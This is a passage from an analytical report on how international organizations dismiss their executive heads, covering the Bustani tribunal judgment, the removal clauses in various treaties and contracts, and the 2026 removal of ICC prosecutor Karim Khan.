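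The last obstacle was a rule that staff must go to an internal Appeals Council before the tribunal. Bustani would have had to appeal a vote of the Conference to a body set up under his own authority, then wait for his successor to make the final decision. Both sides agreed that this made no sense. The OPCW concluded that he could not sue, but the tribunal concluded that he could come to it directly.

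### What the tribunal decided

Although the OPCW lost, the tribunal agreed that members had convened the special session correctly and that the Conference had broad competence over matters concerning the secretariat. It also did not rule out ending a fixed term early.

The tribunal objected to the grounds and the procedure. The Conference had given "lack of confidence" as its only reason, and the tribunal called the stated reasons "extremely vague". The tribunal was willing to assume that the majority agreed with the American charges, but the decision did not contain them, so the Conference had in effect removed Bustani at will.

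The tribunal held that allowing this would be an "unacceptable violation" of the principles on which international organizations work. It reasoned that officials must be independent, and that a limited term helps protect the independence of a head. If the organ that appoints the head has "unfettered discretion" to end the term, the head is exposed to pressure and political change.

The tribunal said that dismissal might exceptionally be justified for grave misconduct. Because such a dismissal is a punishment, the accused must first be able to put up an effective defence "before an independent and impartial body". Bustani had no such hearing, so his dismissal breached his contract and the general principles of international civil service law. The tribunal did not decide whether the Conference could act without the Council's recommendation or had misused its authority by giving in to American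 pressure.

The tribunal set the decision aside and awarded Bustani his salary and allowances up to 12 May 2005, except for his representation allowance and minus anything the OPCW had paid him on leaving. It also awarded him 50,000 euros in moral damages and 5,000 euros in costs. He had asked for a million in moral damages, which he intended to give back to the OPCW for its work in developing countries. He did not ask for his job back, so the tribunal never had to decide whether he or Pfirter, who had held the post for a year, was the lawful director-general.

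### What the critics said

Klabbers (2004), in *The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT*, asks whether the judgment is "constitutionalism in disguise". By constitutionalism he means, broadly, legal limits on what international organizations may do. He thinks the tribunal took a shortcut by reviewing a highly political decision as if it were an ordinary administrative one, without admitting that it was doing so. He does not object to the review itself, which he considers at least a step towards a constitutional approach. *Casenote* similarly criticizes the tribunal for treating Bustani mostly as an employee and only occasionally considering the head's constitutional role.

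One reply is that the tribunal did rely on the head's wider role where it mattered most. It would not have needed to discuss the principles on which international organizations work if it had seen Bustani only as an employee with a broken contract. The ruling's practical effect was also modest, since the OPCW had to pay Bustani but kept its new director-general. And he had few other ways to seek a remedy. The OPCW suggested that he could have tried negotiation, mediation or arbitration, but negotiation and arbitration depend on the organization's agreement, and a mediator cannot order it to pay.

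Abe's criticisms are more technical, and some of them are hard to answer. The OPCW's staff rules consistently use "staff members" for people under the Director-General. Neither receiving the same benefits as the staff nor being an international civil servant makes someone a staff member. The tribunal's reading also creates two kinds of staff member and exempts one of them from the internal appeal that the rules require. In a 1983 case about whether an age limit applied to the ILO's own director-general, the tribunal reasoned that the drafters would have written the rule differently if they had meant it to cover the head. It is hard to see why it read the OPCW's rules more broadly.

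The best defence of the tribunal is that it gave more weight to the result than to the wording. Without its jurisdiction, Bustani would have had a contract that no court could enforce. But Abe is probably right that the texts alone do not give it jurisdiction, and an organization can presumably exclude its head from that jurisdiction expressly.

Abe also disputes the finding that Bustani had no procedural protection. Bustani sent all member states a 61-point rebuttal of the charges before the session and spoke in his own defence there. Abe finds it very strange that the OPCW did not mention this to the tribunal and thinks it might have changed the outcome, though he acknowledges doubt about whether the Conference was independent and impartial.

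That doubt seems decisive. Of the 48 states that voted to dismiss Bustani, 33 had sponsored the motion, so most of the majority had taken a side before he spoke. The tribunal also found that the Conference "felt bound" to act at the "insistent request" of the United States, a finding that Stanič (2004) singles out in *Bustani v. Organisation For the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. Bustani had offered to submit to an investigation by any independent body, possibly through the UN Secretary-General, but he said the United States told the Council it was unwilling to accept the offer. Such an investigation would have come much closer to what the tribunal required.

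### What the judgment allows

After Judgment 2232, an organization that accepts the tribunal's jurisdiction cannot lawfully end a head's fixed term merely because members have lost confidence, at least where its treaty has no removal clause. Nor can it dismiss the head for misconduct without a proper hearing. Members can still decline to renew the appointment, or dismiss the head for grave misconduct after an independent body has heard the defence. The tribunal therefore also rejected the legal adviser's absolute position. Abe considers its acceptance that members can dismiss a head one of the judgment's main contributions.

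The judgment probably does not affect treaties that expressly allow removal at will. The tribunal's language about unfettered discretion is broad enough to cover them, but the treaty in that case had no rule on removal, and a head who takes office under an at-will clause has accepted that risk.

A treaty like the Chemical Weapons Convention leaves unclear whether members can dismiss a head who is incompetent, too ill to work, or unwilling to carry out the plenary body's decisions. Douglas Scott, the president of a Canadian group that monitored disarmament treaties, told delegates in 2002 that lawful grounds for dismissal would include corruption, exceeding the head's legal powers, and disregarding directions from the Conference or the Council. He found nothing of this kind in the American list. The tribunal mentioned only grave misconduct. Deliberate defiance of the Conference might qualify,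 but incompetence probably would not, and illness is not misconduct.

The judgment is also a weak deterrent because the compensation is small for a government. Pfirter's starting salary, at the rate for an official with dependants, was $142,813 a year after the internal staff levy. At that rate, salary for the three years and three weeks left in Bustani's term would total about $437,000, before allowances. In April 2002, the United States still owed six million euros of its contribution. A government that wants to remove a head and can find the votes may consider the compensation worth paying, particularly as all the members share the cost.

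An organization that loses such a case has limited options for challenging the judgment. Abe explains that the OPCW could have asked the International Court of Justice for a binding opinion, but only on whether the tribunal had jurisdiction or had made a fundamental procedural error. The Court never gave an opinion in Bustani's case.

It is unclear how far other tribunals would follow the judgment. No later judgment seems to have applied it to another dismissed head, and such dismissals are rare. The International Criminal Court's members removed their prosecutor in 2026, but their treaty has a removal clause, so the question did not arise. The tribunal claimed support from the established case law of all international administrative tribunals, but only for the principle that civil servants must be independent. Another court could accept that principle and still decide that a plenary body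 may dismiss the head it appointed.

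## What do the existing removal clauses say?

José Bustani could tell the tribunal that his treaty had no removal clause, but a managing director of the International Monetary Fund could not, because the Fund's founding treaty lets its board end the appointment whenever it chooses. Other treaties require more votes or a reason, and in the European Union only a court can order the removal of some officials.

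### Removal at will by the board

The delegates who founded the IMF and the World Bank in 1944 wrote almost the same removal clause for both. In the original IMF text, available online from the National Library of New Zealand, the managing director "shall cease to hold office when the Executive Directors so decide". The current version differs only in the name of the board. Central Banking's *IMF could remove Strauss-Kahn from post if required* quoted it in 2011, after New York police arrested the managing director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn. The World Bank's *IBRD Articles of Agreement* (2012) contain the same sentence as the 1944 IMF text, except that "President" replaces "Managing Director".

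The sentence doesn't require grounds, a notice period or a hearing. It doesn't set a majority either, so the Bank's general rule of a majority of the votes cast applies. Countries' votes depend mainly on their shares. A quorum is a majority of the directors, who must together hold at least half of the total voting power, so directors with slightly more than a quarter of the votes could in theory dismiss a president at a poorly attended meeting. A director elected by several countries must cast all their votes together, so a country's votes can count towards dismissing a president it wants to keep.

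The president chairs the directors' meetings, and the Articles make no exception for a meeting about the president's own dismissal. The chair votes only to break a tie.

An organization's head can have a fixed term and still be removable at will. Under the *By-Laws of the International Monetary Fund*, the managing director has a five-year contract, which the board may renew. Without renewal, the appointment lasts at most five years, and it can end sooner. At the World Bank, the governors, who represent all the member countries, set the terms of the president's contract. If they promised compensation for early dismissal, the board could still dismiss the president, but the Bank would have to pay.

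The Bank's Articles also forbid members to try to influence the president, much as Article 100 of the UN Charter does for the Secretary-General. The drafters evidently thought a head could be independent of each government and still depend on the board. The tribunal in Bustani's case thought such dependence would expose a head to pressure, though his treaty did not provide for that dependence.

The World Bank's board doesn't need a reason to remove the president. Its ethics committee can, however, investigate alleged misconduct by the president (World Bank, 2020). Directors answer to different governments, and an investigation gives them findings they can agree on.

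### Dismissal by the majority that appoints

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) founded the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's Council, in which each member state has one vote, appoints a director-general by a two-thirds majority of all member states and may dismiss the director-general "by the same majority". The 1975 convention of the European Space Agency (ESA), published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO 1981), has an almost identical rule. Neither convention requires grounds for dismissal.

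These directors therefore depend entirely on the number of votes, as the president of the World Bank does, but they need far fewer supporters. A director-general stays in office if just over a third of the members do not vote for dismissal, whether they are loyal, undecided or absent. A CERN member that owes too much in contributions can lose its vote but still counts as one of "all the Member States", so losing its vote has the same effect as voting to keep the director.

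Both conventions also let the Council postpone choosing a successor and appoint an acting head, whose powers it decides. Members who agree that a director must go therefore don't have to agree on a replacement first. The director-general attends Council meetings without a vote, so a director facing dismissal would normally be present, though neither text gives the director a right to speak in their own defence. The two texts are so similar that the ESA's drafters must have borrowed from CERN's, and they are better evidence of one good model than of two independent decisions.

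The same principle gives a very different result at ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in southern France. Its members are China, Euratom (the European Union's atomic energy community), India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006) includes the founding agreement, under which ITER's Council decides on the "appointment, replacement and extension of the term of office" of the director-general. These decisions must be unanimous, so any one member can keep a director in office until the five-year term ends.

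The agreement never uses the word "dismissal". Its word "replacement" adds nothing to "appointment", which already covers filling a vacancy, unless it includes removing a sitting director. A director could still argue that "replacement" means only filling a vacancy. That reading isn't absurd, and the drafters could have ruled it out with a few more words.

ITER's members can criticize a director more easily than they can remove one. The Council appoints an outside assessor to examine the organization's management. If members cannot reach consensus on the appointment, they vote, with votes weighted by their contributions. The largest contributors could therefore commission an assessment, but even if it was damning, a single member could still block the director's removal.

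### Removal because the organization needs it

The Organization of American States (OAS) is the main political organization of the Americas. Under Article 116 of its Charter, the General Assembly may remove the Secretary General by a vote of two-thirds of the member states "whenever the proper functioning of the Organization so demands". This is a higher threshold than the absolute majority needed to elect one. The same clause lets the Assembly remove the Assistant Secretary General, who would otherwise take over.

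The Assembly can remove the Secretary General of the Organization of American States (OAS) when the organization's functioning demands it. This ground does not require wrongdoing, so an illness, a breakdown in relations with the staff or incompetence could all satisfy it. The Assembly alone judges whether the ground is met, and it also has a lot of control over how the organization functions. It approves the budget and adopts the general standards that govern the secretariat, according to the Charter text published by the OAS.

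The clause is close to removal at will with a higher threshold, but opponents of a motion can object by asking what exactly has stopped working. A World Bank director can ask the same question, but nothing in the Articles makes the answer relevant.

### Counting states and shares

*Governance of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Comparative Context* (Lichtenstein, 2018) describes how each new regional development bank built on the arrangements of the World Bank and its other predecessors because lenders and borrowers already knew and trusted those arrangements. Lichtenstein was the first general counsel of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which opened in Beijing in 2016.

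Unlike the World Bank, the Inter-American and Asian development banks gave the choice of president to their governors. The African Development Bank originally left the choice to its directors but later changed its charter to give it to the governors. Dismissal by governors is slower because they are usually ministers who meet once a year, while the World Bank's executive directors work at its headquarters in continuous session.

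Under Article 34 of the Asian Development Bank's charter, dismissing the president takes two-thirds of all governors, who must hold at least two-thirds of the total voting power. Electing one takes only a majority on both counts. The threshold for governors stops a few rich members from dismissing a president whom most members want to keep, while the threshold for voting power stops many small members from dismissing one whom the main contributors support.

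The AIIB's drafters started from that charter and raised the threshold again. Under the agreement, as published by the UK government, the governors elect, suspend or remove the president by a "Super Majority", which is two-thirds of all governors holding at least three-quarters of the total voting power. Any member with more than a quarter of the votes can therefore keep a president in office. China, the largest shareholder and the bank's host, has had about 26%.

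The AIIB agreement is unusual in mentioning suspension, but the power would be hard to use because the governors need as many votes to suspend a president as to remove one. Members who can assemble that majority may as well remove the president. Suspension is most useful in the first days of a scandal, when nobody yet knows whether the accusations are true, so a useful clause would let a smaller or faster body suspend the head for a limited time.

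At the International Fund for Agricultural Development, where only weighted votes count, the Governing Council appoints the president by two-thirds of the total number of votes and may terminate the appointment by the same majority. An amendment (United Nations, 1987) lengthened the president's term from three years to four but left the termination rule unchanged, so a bad president could serve a year longer unless members reached that majority.

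### Removal by a court

In the European Union, governments that want to remove a member of the European Commission, the EU's executive, must ask the Court of Justice. Under Article 247 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Court may "compulsorily retire" any commissioner, including the president, who is guilty of serious misconduct or "no longer fulfils the conditions required for the performance of his duties". The governments can apply to the Court by a simple majority vote in the Council, and so can the Commission. The European Parliament can separately force the whole Commission to resign by passing a motion of censure.

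If a commissioner breaches the obligations of the office, for instance by taking another job, the Court can withdraw pension rights instead of dismissing the commissioner. Most removal clauses offer no milder penalty, so members must either dismiss the head or do nothing.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the euro countries, gives its president stronger protection from removal. The president is one of six members of the Executive Board. Under the ECB's statute, a board member can be retired on the same grounds as a commissioner, but only the Executive Board or the Governing Council can apply to the Court. The Governing Council consists of the Executive Board and the governors of the euro countries' central banks. The political leaders who appoint the Executive Board therefore cannot start a case.

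This makes it very difficult for a government to punish an interest-rate decision it dislikes. It also makes any case depend on colleagues who may be reluctant to accuse one of their own, or who may have approved the conduct themselves. The Commission's rule reduces this problem because governments can apply too.

A court case also gives the accused an independent hearing before any dismissal, which Bustani did not get. But it takes time, and the Court may find the evidence insufficient. This arrangement also requires a permanent court with authority over both the official and the governments. Most international organizations have at best an administrative tribunal, which can decide whether a dismissal was lawful only after it has happened.

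### Article 46 of the Rome Statute

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), has legal grounds for removal like the EU's but leaves the decision to governments. Article 46 covers the Court's judges, registrar and prosecutor, and member states used it to remove the prosecutor, Karim Khan, in July 2026. The prosecutor heads an independent office within the Court, not the whole institution, but the position resembles that of an executive head because the prosecutor is elected by member states and manages a large staff.

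The grounds for removal are serious misconduct, a serious breach of duty, and inability to perform the functions of the office. The Court's Rules of Procedure and Evidence define the first two. Misconduct in the course of official duties must cause, or be likely to cause, serious harm to the administration of justice or the Court's internal functioning. A breach of duty must involve gross negligence or a knowing violation. The accused official must have a full opportunity to present evidence and make submissions. The rules also allow suspension until the final decision if the allegation is serious enough.

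Under Article 46, removing a judge takes the votes of two-thirds of all member states, and two-thirds of the other judges must first recommend it. Removing the prosecutor takes an absolute majority of member states and no recommendation. Both ballots are secret, so governments can't easily check whether others voted as they promised. The article requires that the official "is found" to have committed the misconduct, but it doesn't name the body that makes the finding. Members are unlikely to agree on a body in the middle of a case, when they already know which choice would help their side.

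### The clauses compared

The table gives the main features of each clause. A dash means the clause has no rule on the point, though the organization's other rules may.

| Office | Who decides | Who may propose | Majority | Grounds | Right to be heard | Interim suspension | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF managing director, World Bank president | Executive board | — | Majority of votes cast, weighted mainly by financial stake | None needed | — | — | — |
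| CERN and ESA directors-general | Council | — | Two-thirds of all members | None needed | — | — | — |
| ITER director-general | Council | — | Unanimity | None needed | — | — | — |
| OAS Secretary General | General Assembly | — | Two-thirds of all members | Proper functioning of the organization | — | — | — |
| Asian Development Bank president | Board of Governors | — | Two-thirds of governors, with two-thirds of votes | None needed | — | — | — |
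| AIIB president | Board of Governors | — | Two-thirds of governors, with three-quarters of votes | None needed | — | Yes, by the same majority | — |
| International Fund for Agricultural Development president | Governing Council | — | Two-thirds of all votes | None needed | — | — | — |
| European Commission member | Court of Justice | Governments in the Council, or the Commission | Judges decide | Serious misconduct, or no longer meeting the conditions of office | Yes, in court | Through the Court's general power to order interim measures | None |
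| ECB Executive Board member | Court of Justice | Governing Council or Executive Board | Judges decide | Same as for the Commission | Yes, in court | Same as for the Commission | None |
| ICC prosecutor (Rome Statute, Article 46) | Assembly of States Parties | — | Absolute majority, by secret ballot | Serious misconduct, serious breach of duty, or inability | Yes, with evidence | Yes, under the Court's rules | — |
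| WHO Director-General (contract) | Health Assembly | Executive Board | — | "Reasons of exceptional gravity" | Yes | — | Administrative tribunal |

A right to be heard appears only in the rows where members or judges must establish a ground. This makes some sense, since a director has little to rebut if the members need no reason. But a hearing could still be useful under removal at will, because some voters may be acting on false information.

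### A removal clause in a contract

The WHO is the only organization in the table whose removal rule is in the head's contract rather than in a treaty or statute. The World Health Assembly can end the 2022 contract only for exceptionally grave reasons likely to harm the organization, and only if the Executive Board proposes it.

The termination clause has the same wording in WHO's *Draft Contract* (1997), which the Executive Board received with a note that the text followed the 1993 contract apart from changes in pay. In 2022 the Assembly added a paragraph committing the Director-General to responsible management and "an ethical culture", but it did not change the termination clause. A Director-General who breaks the newer commitments can therefore keep the post unless the breach is also exceptionally grave.

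Members can change a contract more easily than a constitution. An amendment to the WHO's constitution needs a two-thirds vote of the Assembly and then acceptance by two-thirds of the member states, which can take many years. A new contract needs one decision, so after a bad experience members can change the terms before the next appointment. The Director-General also signs the contract and so can't easily claim later that the power to dismiss came as a surprise. The tribunal named in the Staff Rules makes the final decision in disputes. This settles in advance the question of jurisdiction, which took up much of Bustani's case.

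But the members can't easily change the contract during a term of office. It allows the Assembly to review the Director-General's pay and representation allowance, after consultation, but has no similar provision for the rest of the contract. If the termination clause proved too weak, members would probably need the Director-General's agreement to strengthen it, though they could write a better one for the successor.

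A future Assembly could also weaken or omit the clause, perhaps because a strong candidate or a powerful supporter asked it to. The members approved the 2022 contract on the day they appointed Tedros, which is a bad time to negotiate the terms for dismissing him. A treaty clause would apply to everyone who holds the office, whatever the members think of them when they are appointed.

The wording also has a gap that a treaty clause would be less likely to have. When the term expires or the Director-General resigns, both "the appointment and this Contract" terminate. The dismissal clause mentions only the contract. The Assembly presumably means to end both, but a dismissed Director-General could argue that the Assembly had ended the employment and not the appointment. The 1997 draft has the same difference, so it is probably an old oversight.

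The WHO Director-General's contract doesn't set a majority for termination. Under the WHO's constitution, most questions need a simple majority of members present and voting, and important questions need two-thirds. Dismissal isn't on the constitution's list of important questions, but the Assembly can add to the list by a simple majority. In a close case, delegates would first argue over which majority applied, knowing which one favored their side.

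The process is also slow. The Assembly usually meets in May. If the Board proposed termination at its January session and the Assembly agreed in May, the six months' notice would run until November. Without a suspension, the Director-General would stay in charge for those ten months.

### From an investigation to a dismissal

In 2025 the WHO's members approved a procedure for investigating a Director-General, which could supply the facts the contract requires. After a full investigation, the officers of the Executive Board (its chair, vice-chairs and rapporteur) decide whether to close the case or begin disciplinary proceedings, according to Health Policy Watch. The obvious next step would be for the Board to propose termination and the Assembly to hear the Director-General.

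With an outside investigator's report, delegates who are unsure about the accusations could rely on findings that neither the accuser nor the accused had written. If the Director-General later went to the tribunal, the WHO could also point to a stated ground and evidence for it, neither of which the OPCW had in Bustani's case. The report alone might not meet the tribunal's demand for an impartial hearing. An investigator can gather evidence and listen to the accused, but governments would still decide whether the facts justified dismissal.

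The investigator may also not be independent. The WHO's expert oversight committee chooses from a pool of outside firms or bodies, but two of the three people in the committee's own secretariat belong to the Director-General's leadership team. If several investigators are equally suitable, the WHO's secretariat narrows the list further. A Director-General who wanted a friendly investigator would therefore have subordinates involved at both stages. They might not help, and a well-known outside investigator has a reputation to protect, but having another organization choose would easily avoid the suspicion.

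The Board's officers can close a case even after a full investigation has found misconduct. The contract gives the Board the sole right to propose termination, so an Assembly that disagreed with the officers would have no clear way to act on the report. This protects the Director-General from hasty removal by the Assembly, but it also lets a few officials keep a Director-General in office despite proven misconduct.

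The procedure and the contract apply to different situations. In the Assembly's 2025 agenda, the WHO described the procedure as one for "potential allegations" against Directors-General, which doesn't fit a Director-General who has a severe stroke, since there is no wrongdoing to allege. The contract's wording might still cover this case, because an incapacitated head could well prejudice the organization's interests. But the members have no agreed way to establish that the person can't work, which would require medical judgment more than an investigation.

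It is also unclear what happens if the investigation finds misconduct that is less than exceptionally grave. The contract's only penalty is termination, and disciplinary rules written for the Director-General's subordinates are hard to apply to the Director-General. The Board's officers might have to choose between overstating how grave the misconduct was and leaving it unpunished.

### Vague grounds and listed grounds

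Any of the clauses in the table would let members dismiss a director-general who took bribes, if they had the votes or, in the EU, persuaded the Court. The clauses could lead to different outcomes in less obvious cases.

The ICC and EU rules have a separate ground that would cover a director-general who is too ill to work, and the OAS wording easily covers illness too. If a clause listed only misconduct, the members would have to wait or ask the person's family to arrange a resignation. A list of grounds covers only the cases its drafters thought of, so they should first check that it covers illness.

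A director-general may also be honest and healthy but bad at the job. Under the OAS clause, the Assembly can remove someone whose poor management is damaging the organization. Under the Rome Statute, it would have to show gross negligence or a knowing breach, and ordinary incompetence is neither. The WHO's phrase falls somewhere in between. It requires a serious reason but doesn't restrict the kind of reason, so a financial collapse might qualify and chronic low morale probably wouldn't.

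Members would presumably regard a head's refusal to carry out a lawful decision of the plenary body as the strongest reason to act. A list of grounds that includes serious breach of duty probably covers such a refusal, but the head may reply that the decision was unlawful or that obeying it would have meant taking instructions from one government. The listed ground then turns a power struggle into a legal dispute, which is an advantage if an impartial body can settle it but otherwise causes delay.

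The most important test of a removal clause is whether it protects a head who has done the job properly and angered powerful members. Clauses that list specific grounds, such as misconduct, protect this person best, because publishing an unwelcome report is not misconduct. A clause that allows removal whenever the organization's functioning requires it gives much less protection, because members can help to create the problem they complain about. Under the OAS wording, a government could withhold its contribution, as Bustani said the United States had threatened to do, and then argue that the resulting financial crisis meant the organization needed a new head to function properly.

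A drafter could answer this by excluding harm that members cause by withholding money or cooperation. No clause in the table has such an exclusion, and it would be hard to apply when a government had several reasons for not paying, some of them legitimate.

Vague grounds are harder for a tribunal to review. Judges can ask whether a head took a bribe, but they are poorly placed to decide whether an organization would work better under somebody else, and they would probably defer to the members on that question. Even a vague ground requires members to give a reason connected to its wording, and a tribunal that called "lack of confidence" extremely vague could ask for details of what had gone wrong.

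Listed grounds have a less obvious disadvantage for the head. Governments that want a change of leadership but can dismiss only for misconduct have an incentive to find misconduct, or to describe a policy disagreement as a breach of duty. The World Bank's directors can dismiss its president at will without proving anything, but a head removed for serious misconduct leaves with a finding that may end a career, and will therefore fight much harder to stay. Members who merely want someone else may find it easier to remove the head at will by a high majority than to try to prove a charge they don't fully believe.

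## What happened when removal clauses were used?

Governments removed Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), on 24 July 2026 under a clause that requires serious misconduct or another listed ground. In September 2022, the governors of the Inter-American Development Bank dismissed its president, Mauricio Claver-Carone, under a clause that requires no ground. Both men were accused over a relationship with a subordinate and denied the accusations, so their cases are about the fairest comparison of the two kinds of clause on record.

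Khan, the prosecutor, headed only one organ of the Court. The judges elect a president from among themselves and a registrar runs the administration, so his removal, unlike a director-general's, left other leaders in place. But the prosecutor, like most executive heads, may not act on outside instructions, and his case is a rare example of an assembly of governments voting on removal under a detailed for-cause clause.

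### Article 46 and its rules

Article 46 of the Rome Statute also covers the deputy prosecutors and the deputy registrar. Its three grounds for removal are serious misconduct, serious breach of duty and inability to do the job. Removing the prosecutor takes an absolute majority, or 63 of the 125 members, of the Assembly of States Parties, the Court's plenary body. The same majority can remove a deputy prosecutor, but only if the prosecutor recommends it. The judges decide whether to remove the registrar.

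The accused may present and receive evidence and make submissions but may take no other part in the consideration of the matter, a restriction that became important in July.

The Court's Rules of Procedure and Evidence also cover conduct outside official duties if it is grave and likely to seriously harm the Court's standing. A less serious offence can lead to a reprimand or a fine of up to six months' salary.

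The Assembly's own rules mostly determine how an accusation reaches a vote. *Q&A on the Disciplinary Proceedings involving the ICC Prosecutor* (2026), by the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH) and five other groups, explains the process. A panel of judicial experts advises the Bureau, a committee of 21 member states that runs the Assembly's business between sessions, on whether the facts amount to serious misconduct, a lesser offence or neither. If the panel finds serious misconduct, the case goes to the Assembly even if the Bureau disagrees. Otherwise, the Bureau can impose a lesser penalty, close the case, or reject the advice and recommend removal.

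If the Assembly votes against removal, the Bureau must impose a lesser penalty. The six groups conclude that the Assembly does not decide whether to exonerate the prosecutor. Governments that vote against removal because they believe nothing happened would in effect be voting for a reprimand, which is a strange result.

The Bureau, not the Assembly, decides whether to suspend the prosecutor, who stays on full pay.

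Members created part of this procedure while the case was under way. The Bureau agreed to set up the panel in June 2025, thirteen months after the first report about Khan. A month later, it limited the panel to advising on the legal character of the facts. The Assembly amended both sets of rules on 5 December 2025, six days before the investigators' report arrived.

### From the first report to the suspension

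A third party reported the allegations against Khan to the Court's internal watchdog, the Independent Oversight Mechanism, on 3 May 2024. The woman declined to file a complaint and would neither confirm nor deny the facts, so the watchdog decided not to investigate at that stage. The allegations became public on 24 October, and four days later Khan asked the watchdog to investigate. The watchdog cited the perception of possible conflicts of interest and told the Bureau that it would not object to an outside inquiry if the woman wanted one. The Assembly's president then asked the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services to investigate.

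Khan went on voluntary leave on 18 May 2025, and his two deputies took over. For a year after the first report of alleged misconduct, he had remained in charge of people who might have been witnesses. According to media reports that FIDH cites, the accusations included retaliation against staff who had reported the alleged misconduct.

The UN investigators delivered their report in December 2025. They found evidence of non-consensual sexual contact in Khan's office, at his home and on official trips (Brussels Signal, 2026). His lead lawyer, Tayab Ali, said that none of the report's 137 findings was that Khan had committed misconduct (Alacaci, 2026). Both descriptions could be accurate, because the investigators were asked to establish facts and the judges' panel to classify them.

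The panel's three judges reported on 9 March 2026. Ali said they had decided unanimously that the findings did not establish misconduct or a breach of duty. But the Bureau thought Khan had had an inappropriate sexual relationship with a junior lawyer and should be dismissed, according to documents seen by Reuters and reported in Prothom Alo's *International Criminal Court members dismiss prosecutor Khan over sexual misconduct allegation*. On 8 June the Bureau referred the case to the Assembly by a qualified majority and suspended him.

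The panel and the Bureau may have disagreed because they used different standards of proof, but this is a guess, since neither the panel's report nor the Bureau's full reasoning is public. Khan's lawyers said the judges had found the evidence insufficient to establish the allegations "beyond a reasonable doubt", according to The Media Line's *ICC Oversight Body Recommends Dismissal of Prosecutor Karim Khan*. Criminal courts use that test, but a governing body might think a lower one is enough in a workplace case.

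They may also have asked different questions. The complainant, who gave her name as Sarah, told CNN that Khan's advances had escalated to physical assault, and that nothing could be consensual between people with such unequal power. Khan's lawyers deny "any sexual relationship of any kind". The Bureau reportedly found an inappropriate relationship, which it could do without deciding whether she had consented. If that was its reasoning, it had less to prove than someone trying to prove assault.

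FIDH argues that overriding the judges was legitimate, since the panel was advisory from the start and the rules provide for the Bureau to disagree with it. That answers the claim that the Bureau broke the rules, but not the claim that the rules are bad. Seatzu (2026), a professor of international law, thought the decision suggested that the main political body had felt obliged to step in where other mechanisms were failing. But a panel whose advice governments can reject protects the accused much less than a judge whose findings bind those governments.

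### The vote

The Assembly met at UN headquarters in New York, where all its members have missions. It agreed without objection to consider the case in private. Eleven members were behind on their contributions and faced losing their votes, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Special session of the Assembly on disciplinary proceedings involving an elected official* (2026). The Assembly waived the penalty for every state that asked, citing the exceptional circumstances.

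The waivers made it harder for a government to gain votes by paying another's debts, a tactic Brazilian newspapers had alleged after the 2002 vote on José Bustani. They also gave votes to states that were about to leave. Venezuela, which had asked for a waiver, announced its withdrawal within hours of the session. Chad, which had also asked for one, announced its withdrawal three days later, as The Straits Times' *International Criminal Court faces challenging search for new prosecutor* (2026) reported.

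Early in the session, Sierra Leone proposed a motion that would have made it harder to remove Khan. The motion failed, and the members moved on to the ballot several hours early, diplomats told the Associated Press (WXXI News, *ICC member states vote to remove chief prosecutor Karim Khan*). The AP did not report the motion's terms.

The Assembly's president, Päivi Kaukoranta, announced that 82 members had found serious misconduct and a serious breach of duty and had voted to remove him, 19 more than the clause requires. Diplomats told AFP that 13 had voted against and 15 had abstained, according to Africanews. The other 15 members must have been absent or unable to vote. Iva Vukusic, a Utrecht University researcher who had followed the case, was surprised by such a decisive result after months of disputes.

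Japan, a member of the Bureau, gave the fullest account of the governments' reasons. Its delegate said that the Rome Statute requires a prosecutor of high moral character and that Khan's conduct had undermined the Court's credibility. Stephen Rapp, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues, thought the evidence was sufficient and told AFP that keeping Khan might be "the end of the court". He expected that failing to act would make the Court more vulnerable to what he considered unfair American attacks. Such consequences would be a poor reason to remove an innocent person, but they are a good reason to take a proven case seriously even when the accused is valuable to the institution.

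### The objections

Khan's lawyers say he never had a fair opportunity to be heard. According to JURIST's *International Criminal Court votes to remove Chief prosecutor following sexual misconduct allegations* (2026), Ali said the Assembly had not let Khan make submissions and had excluded him from the session. According to the United Nations transcript, however, Kaukoranta told the closing session that the materials behind the decision included Khan's written submissions to the panel and the Bureau, so the members had his case in writing.

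Preventing Khan from addressing the members was probably consistent with Article 46, but a person whose career is at stake can reasonably want to speak to the people voting. Bustani was able to address the members who dismissed him, although he did not have an independent panel, as Khan did.

The lawyers also object to the ballot. They say the procedure originally required a separate two-thirds vote on whether serious misconduct had occurred, and that members replaced it during the case with a single motion needing an absolute majority. The dispute arises because Article 46 doesn't say who makes the finding of misconduct. If the finding is a separate decision, it arguably needs the two-thirds majority that the Statute generally requires for the Assembly's decisions on matters of substance. If it is part of the decision to remove, the absolute majority in Article 46 is enough.

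The single-motion reading is simpler and fits the text at least as well. But with a single motion, a government could not record that it believed the accusation but thought removal too harsh, or that it doubted the accusation altogether. Whichever reading is right, changing the procedure while a case is pending gives the losing side a grievance that deciding the procedure beforehand would have avoided.

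Ali also warned that elected officials need protection from removal by processes that are political or that contradict independent judges, according to ARY News' *ICC prosecutor Karim Khan removed over 'serious misconduct'* (2026). This is the most serious objection, because it holds whether or not Khan is innocent. The next prosecutor will know that 63 governments can remove them despite a favorable opinion from three judges.

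Khan intends to challenge the decision through "all available legal mechanisms". Removal cannot be appealed, but Court staff can take complaints to the labor tribunal in Geneva, according to ABC News' *The ICC looks ahead after the ouster of its chief prosecutor* (2026). This is the ILO Administrative Tribunal, which ruled for Bustani. No filing seems to have become public by mid-November 2026, but this is weak evidence that Khan has not filed, since the tribunal does not usually announce the complaints it receives.

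If the tribunal hears the case, the standard of proof could matter a great deal. Its case law on ordinary staff generally requires an organization to prove misconduct beyond reasonable doubt before punishing someone for it. Khan's lawyers say the panel found that the evidence against him did not meet that standard. The Court could reply that its treaty, unlike the one in Bustani's case, expressly gives the decision to the member states. Nobody knows how much weight the tribunal would give that argument.

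### The Inter-American Development Bank in 2022

The Inter-American Development Bank lends to governments in Latin America and the Caribbean. Under its founding agreement, the Board of Governors can remove the president by a majority of the total voting power, without first ordering an investigation. Votes depend on shares, and the United States has about 30% of them, while the borrowing countries together have just over half.

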